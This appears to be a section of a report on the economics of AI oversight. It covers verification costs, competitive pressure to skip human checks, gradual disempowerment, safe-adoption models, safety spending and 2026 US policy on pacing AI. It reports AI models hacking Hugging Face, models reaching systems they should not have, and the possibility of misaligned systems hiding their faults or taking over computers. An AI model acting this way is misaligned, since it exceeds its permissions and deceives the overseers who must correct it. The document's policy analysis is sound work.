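People have to check what AI systems do to notice anything wrong, and their time is limited. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check AI's work will become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens.

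Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first. People can judge these results in seconds, but they can't judge a month of an AI agent's work on a company's accounts that quickly. The danger is the growing set of tasks that AI does cheaply but that are too expensive for anyone to check.

A careful firm can use AI only as fast as it can check the results. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an AI system can decide 1,000 insurance claims a day, and the firm's one expert can properly check 50. The firm earns $10 a claim. One decision in 100 goes badly wrong, costing the firm $200 and other people $2,000. If the firm uses only the decisions its expert has checked, it earns $500 a day before paying the expert. A rival that checks nothing earns $10,000, loses $2,000 on its ten bad decisions and keeps $8,000, while everyone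 else loses $20,000. Skipping the checks is rational for the rival, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push other firms to do the same.

Firms that skip human checking of their AI systems will grow faster than firms that do it, and they will know less about what those systems are doing. Anyone who counts on human checking to slow AI down therefore can't also assume that the checking will get done.

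The number of people able to check AI's work may also shrink. Experts develop their judgement by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI takes over routine work first. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them.

Firms will ask AI to do the checking. Christiano expects this in AI research too, because he thinks large parts of it will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. An AI checker is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss only 1%, but if they share blind spots they still miss 10%. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI will produce false confidence for this reason. The five models behind the 50 incidents caused the same trouble.

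The model may overstate the cost of checking. Checking a finished sudoku is far easier than solving one, and better tools could make other kinds of work easier to check too. Catalini and colleagues call for heavy investment in such tools, and for laws that make firms pay for the damage done by their AI systems. Hanson would also rely on liability. In the example, liability would make the rival firm pay the missing $20,000 only if somebody could trace the ten bad decisions a day back to its AI system, which would take more of the same scarce checking.

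## Whether governments and firms would use the time

If misaligned AI systems reveal their misalignment while people can still stop them, somebody has to act on the evidence. Repairing, restricting or switching off a system costs money, and whoever acts first pays most of the cost. The last step of the argument assumes that governments and firms will pay it.

### Why bottlenecks attract money

Jones points out in his slides that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. Firms pay a lot for these steps, so they have a strong reason to automate them. People dispute how quickly inventors respond, as Coey's argument with the growth models showed, but it is clear enough that high returns encourage inventors to automate these steps.

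Human supervision comes under the same pressure, as the insurance example showed, and the pressure grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a bank's staff take two hours to prepare a loan file and a manager takes 20 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would save 14% of the time. If AI prepares the file in one minute, dropping the check would save 95%, and a rival bank that skips it can answer customers in one minute. The pressure grows even if both banks care about safety as much as before.

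Switching an AI system off also causes a larger loss of output as the system improves. Suppose AI does the first task in the two-task economy with a σ of 0.5, then has to stop, so people take the task back. The table shows the share of spending that went to the first task and the fall in output.

| AI's speed compared with people | Share of spending | Loss if people are as good as before | Loss if people have become half as good |
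|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 48% | 5% | 36% |
| 2 times | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% | 45% | 63% |
| 100 times | 1% | 49% | 66% |

An official who finds a fault early could order the system off and cause only a mild recession. Once AI is ten times as fast, the same order would cut output by nearly half, even though AI's task would by then take only 9% of spending and look minor in national accounts. These losses assume that all AI stops doing that task. They would be much smaller if another company's system could take over, as Smith expects, but that wouldn't help if the systems shared the fault.

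### Losing influence without a takeover

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence step by step, without any sudden takeover, as institutions come to need them less.

Their argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some were set up deliberately, such as elections and customers' freedom to shop elsewhere. Others come from need, because employers have to keep workers willing to turn up, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does this work, the need disappears even though elections continue. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, firms that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying, and a government that lives on taxes from those firms has less reason to resist.

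*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that replacing labour with AI reduces society's incentive to care about people and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what this report calls powerful AI.) Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such dangers as systemic risks, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

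People might keep their political power even if employers no longer needed their labor. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and live fairly well in rich democracies, and Norway has stayed a democracy although oil pays for much of its government. But working people run the institutions that protect pensioners and expect to retire themselves, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. There has never been a country where employers had no use for most adults' labor, so the evidence on either side is thin.

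A slow transition is weak protection against this danger, which also develops slowly. There may be no single incident that alarms people, and each decision to hand over a task may be sensible by itself. A slow transition does help in one way, because people have more bargaining power while the economy still needs their work. They could use those years to secure lasting protections, but they would have to act before most of them felt any loss.

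### What economic models hold fixed

Kulveit thinks most economic models would miss all this. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, he argues that economists change a few numbers in their models but leave the structure of society the same. For example, most models take property rights as given. A property right is often a row in a database, and it is worth something only while a state can and will enforce it, so anyone who assumes that property is secure is also assuming something about who will hold power.

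Models usually take people's preferences as given too. Kulveit compares people's future relationship with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old's relationship with her parents, who can often change what she wants just by pointing out consequences. If AI systems could do that to adults, people's purchases and votes would do little to check them.

He also supposes that an analysis ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result, and that the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The analysis then holds in 0.6% of possible worlds. The calculation makes the case look stronger than it is, because both numbers are invented and two mistakes can cancel out. It is most useful as a warning against relying on many assumptions at once.

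Economists can fairly reply that every model has to hold something fixed, since a model in which everything varies predicts nothing. Kulveit accepts this for narrow models with clearly marked assumptions. He objects when summaries and posts repeat a narrow result without its assumptions. By that standard, Jones and Tonetti don't need a theory of the state to estimate how much perfect software would add to GDP, because the estimate needs only ordinary markets. But the claim that humanity will use the delay to deal with AI is about courts, regulators and voters, and a model that assumes they work normally can't support it.

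Professional habits make the gap slow to close. In a comment on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an economist who works on the subject largely agreed with it and wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and journal editors prefer to play it safe.

### Adopting slowly on purpose

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. In its model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. In the paper's example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and if there is one, it strikes after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the new technology, and half of those sectors can't switch back.

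Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk a little. Under these assumptions, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and to about 3% after 40. So society does best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and to add others as it becomes more confident. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

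Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The first is their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The second is that when the eventual gains are very large, waiting a few years loses only a small part of them. The result depends on the damage being large, and it reverses for sectors where the technology would still be worth using after a disaster.

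Firms would not wait that long, because they bear only part of the harm. If a disaster in a sector would do damage worth four times output and the sector's firms would bear half of that, the formula implies that, with the slower-growing technology, society should wait about 40 years but the firms will adopt after about 29. Firms can also adopt the technology in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. They show that a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm its firms don't bear would correct both problems. If governments can't set taxes that precisely, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would still help.

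The model fits misaligned AI less well than misuse. In the model, years without a disaster are reassuring because disasters strike at random, but a misaligned system that hides its faults could produce the same record. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely firms use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early use might teach people more or might add to the risk. They also study how a technology spreads to ordinary firms, so their 40 years do not slow the laboratories that develop it.

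### What a one per cent risk is worth

Jones asks what safety is worth to people alive today. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. Such a figure can come from the extra pay people accept for small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they are in effect valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of average US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives at least 5% of GDP a year.

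For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that few people think this was optimal.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and it doesn't account for whether spending can reduce that risk. Jones's fuller model does. Its central case assumes a 1% risk within ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, but it falls to zero if spending is five times less effective or if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1% of GDP, while a third justified none.

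In his February 2026 slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year for safety, about a third of 1% of US GDP, easy to justify. A rough check supports him. The spending comes to about $300 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of dying by 0.003 percentage points, valuing a life at $10 million. Ten years of such spending would be justified if it cut a 1% risk to 0.97%. It would not be justified if the research achieved nothing, and nobody knows whether the field could spend $100 billion well. Jones suggests a minimum of 1% of GDP, which would be over $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

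Jones's central case also leaves out future generations and people outside the United States, and counting them would raise the best level of spending. Giving even modest weight to a future population the size of today's nearly doubles it, to 29.5%.

The calculation also doesn't show who would pay. Jones writes that AI laboratories don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else, and suggests taxing AI chips to subsidise safety research. So a large benefit to society doesn't mean anyone will spend the money. Extra money also wouldn't necessarily give researchers enough time to study each generation of models if AI development moved too quickly.

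### How Washington has responded so far

The US government can move quickly against a single company. Soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls dated 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare described the wider arrangement as a de facto licensing system, although the government's official framework for testing models is voluntary.

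The episode is good evidence that governments don't always take years to respond to new technology. Officials already had the legal power, and they used it on one company. It is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to misaligned AI. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and withdrawing a model from customers doesn't remove it from its maker's own computers. The government also acted on a product that everybody knew about. It would be much harder to act against a system that seemed to be working well and that thousands of firms depended on.

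New law has come more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists bills that members of Congress from both parties proposed after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems. By mid-September none had become law, and the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

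On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members would oversee everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

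The controls are sensible, and three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they shouldn't have, including four reported by Anthropic. But a voluntary agreement is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the safety argument most depends on it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared governments facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Yet in the same month, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within days. Governments seem able to use existing powers quickly but to need far longer to agree on new ones.

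### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* (The Indian Express) quotes one signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, as saying that each firm and country gains by accelerating, even if humanity as a whole would be better off if the future didn't "arrive all at once".

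The letter asks for a workable way to slow AI development but doesn't call for anyone to use it yet, which made it easy to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree with one another. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

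In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those in the hack, could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, one such year is worth more than decades of slow growth beforehand, which weakens the argument that the economy's need for nurses and electricians will delay AI enough to keep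 it safe. Earlier years still have some value because governments could use them to pass laws.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments, including before companies train a model or use it internally
- testing and audits, with government power to block a dangerous model
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
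- a limit on how fast AI can improve itself
- safety conditions that companies must meet before making more capable models

Under the fourth proposal, a new model that advances the frontier could not be used to help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. This would deliberately create a bottleneck in AI research. Competition wears away natural bottlenecks, as in the bank example, but a firm that violated a legal one would face a penalty.

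Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and has used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Its 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days it thinks everyone should observe, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Lensman's model predicts for a company acting alone.

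The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that dangerous AI might be six generations away, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

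The response to the Hugging Face hack suggests how long a useful wait would have to be. METR published its investigation on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the hack. A 14-day wait would have ended long before outsiders understood what had happened, but 60 days would probably have been enough. The hack was unusually visible, so a subtler fault could take longer to understand.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

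Some critics distrust the people who would set the pace. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could block it, and that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. This objection is serious if the power to block models is vaguely worded, because an official who can block any model can also favour a friend's. It would be less serious if the law set conditions in advance and let courts review each decision. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and show others how to be careful, but thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that leading also drives the others to go faster.

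Rivalry limits how long any one country can wait. Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait for each generation of models set American companies back by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies didn't wait, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

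The economy's bottlenecks could directly help governments enforce a common pace, because so few firms control the chip supply chain that governments would know which ones to start with. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he accepts any agreement would have to deal with secret cheating. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.
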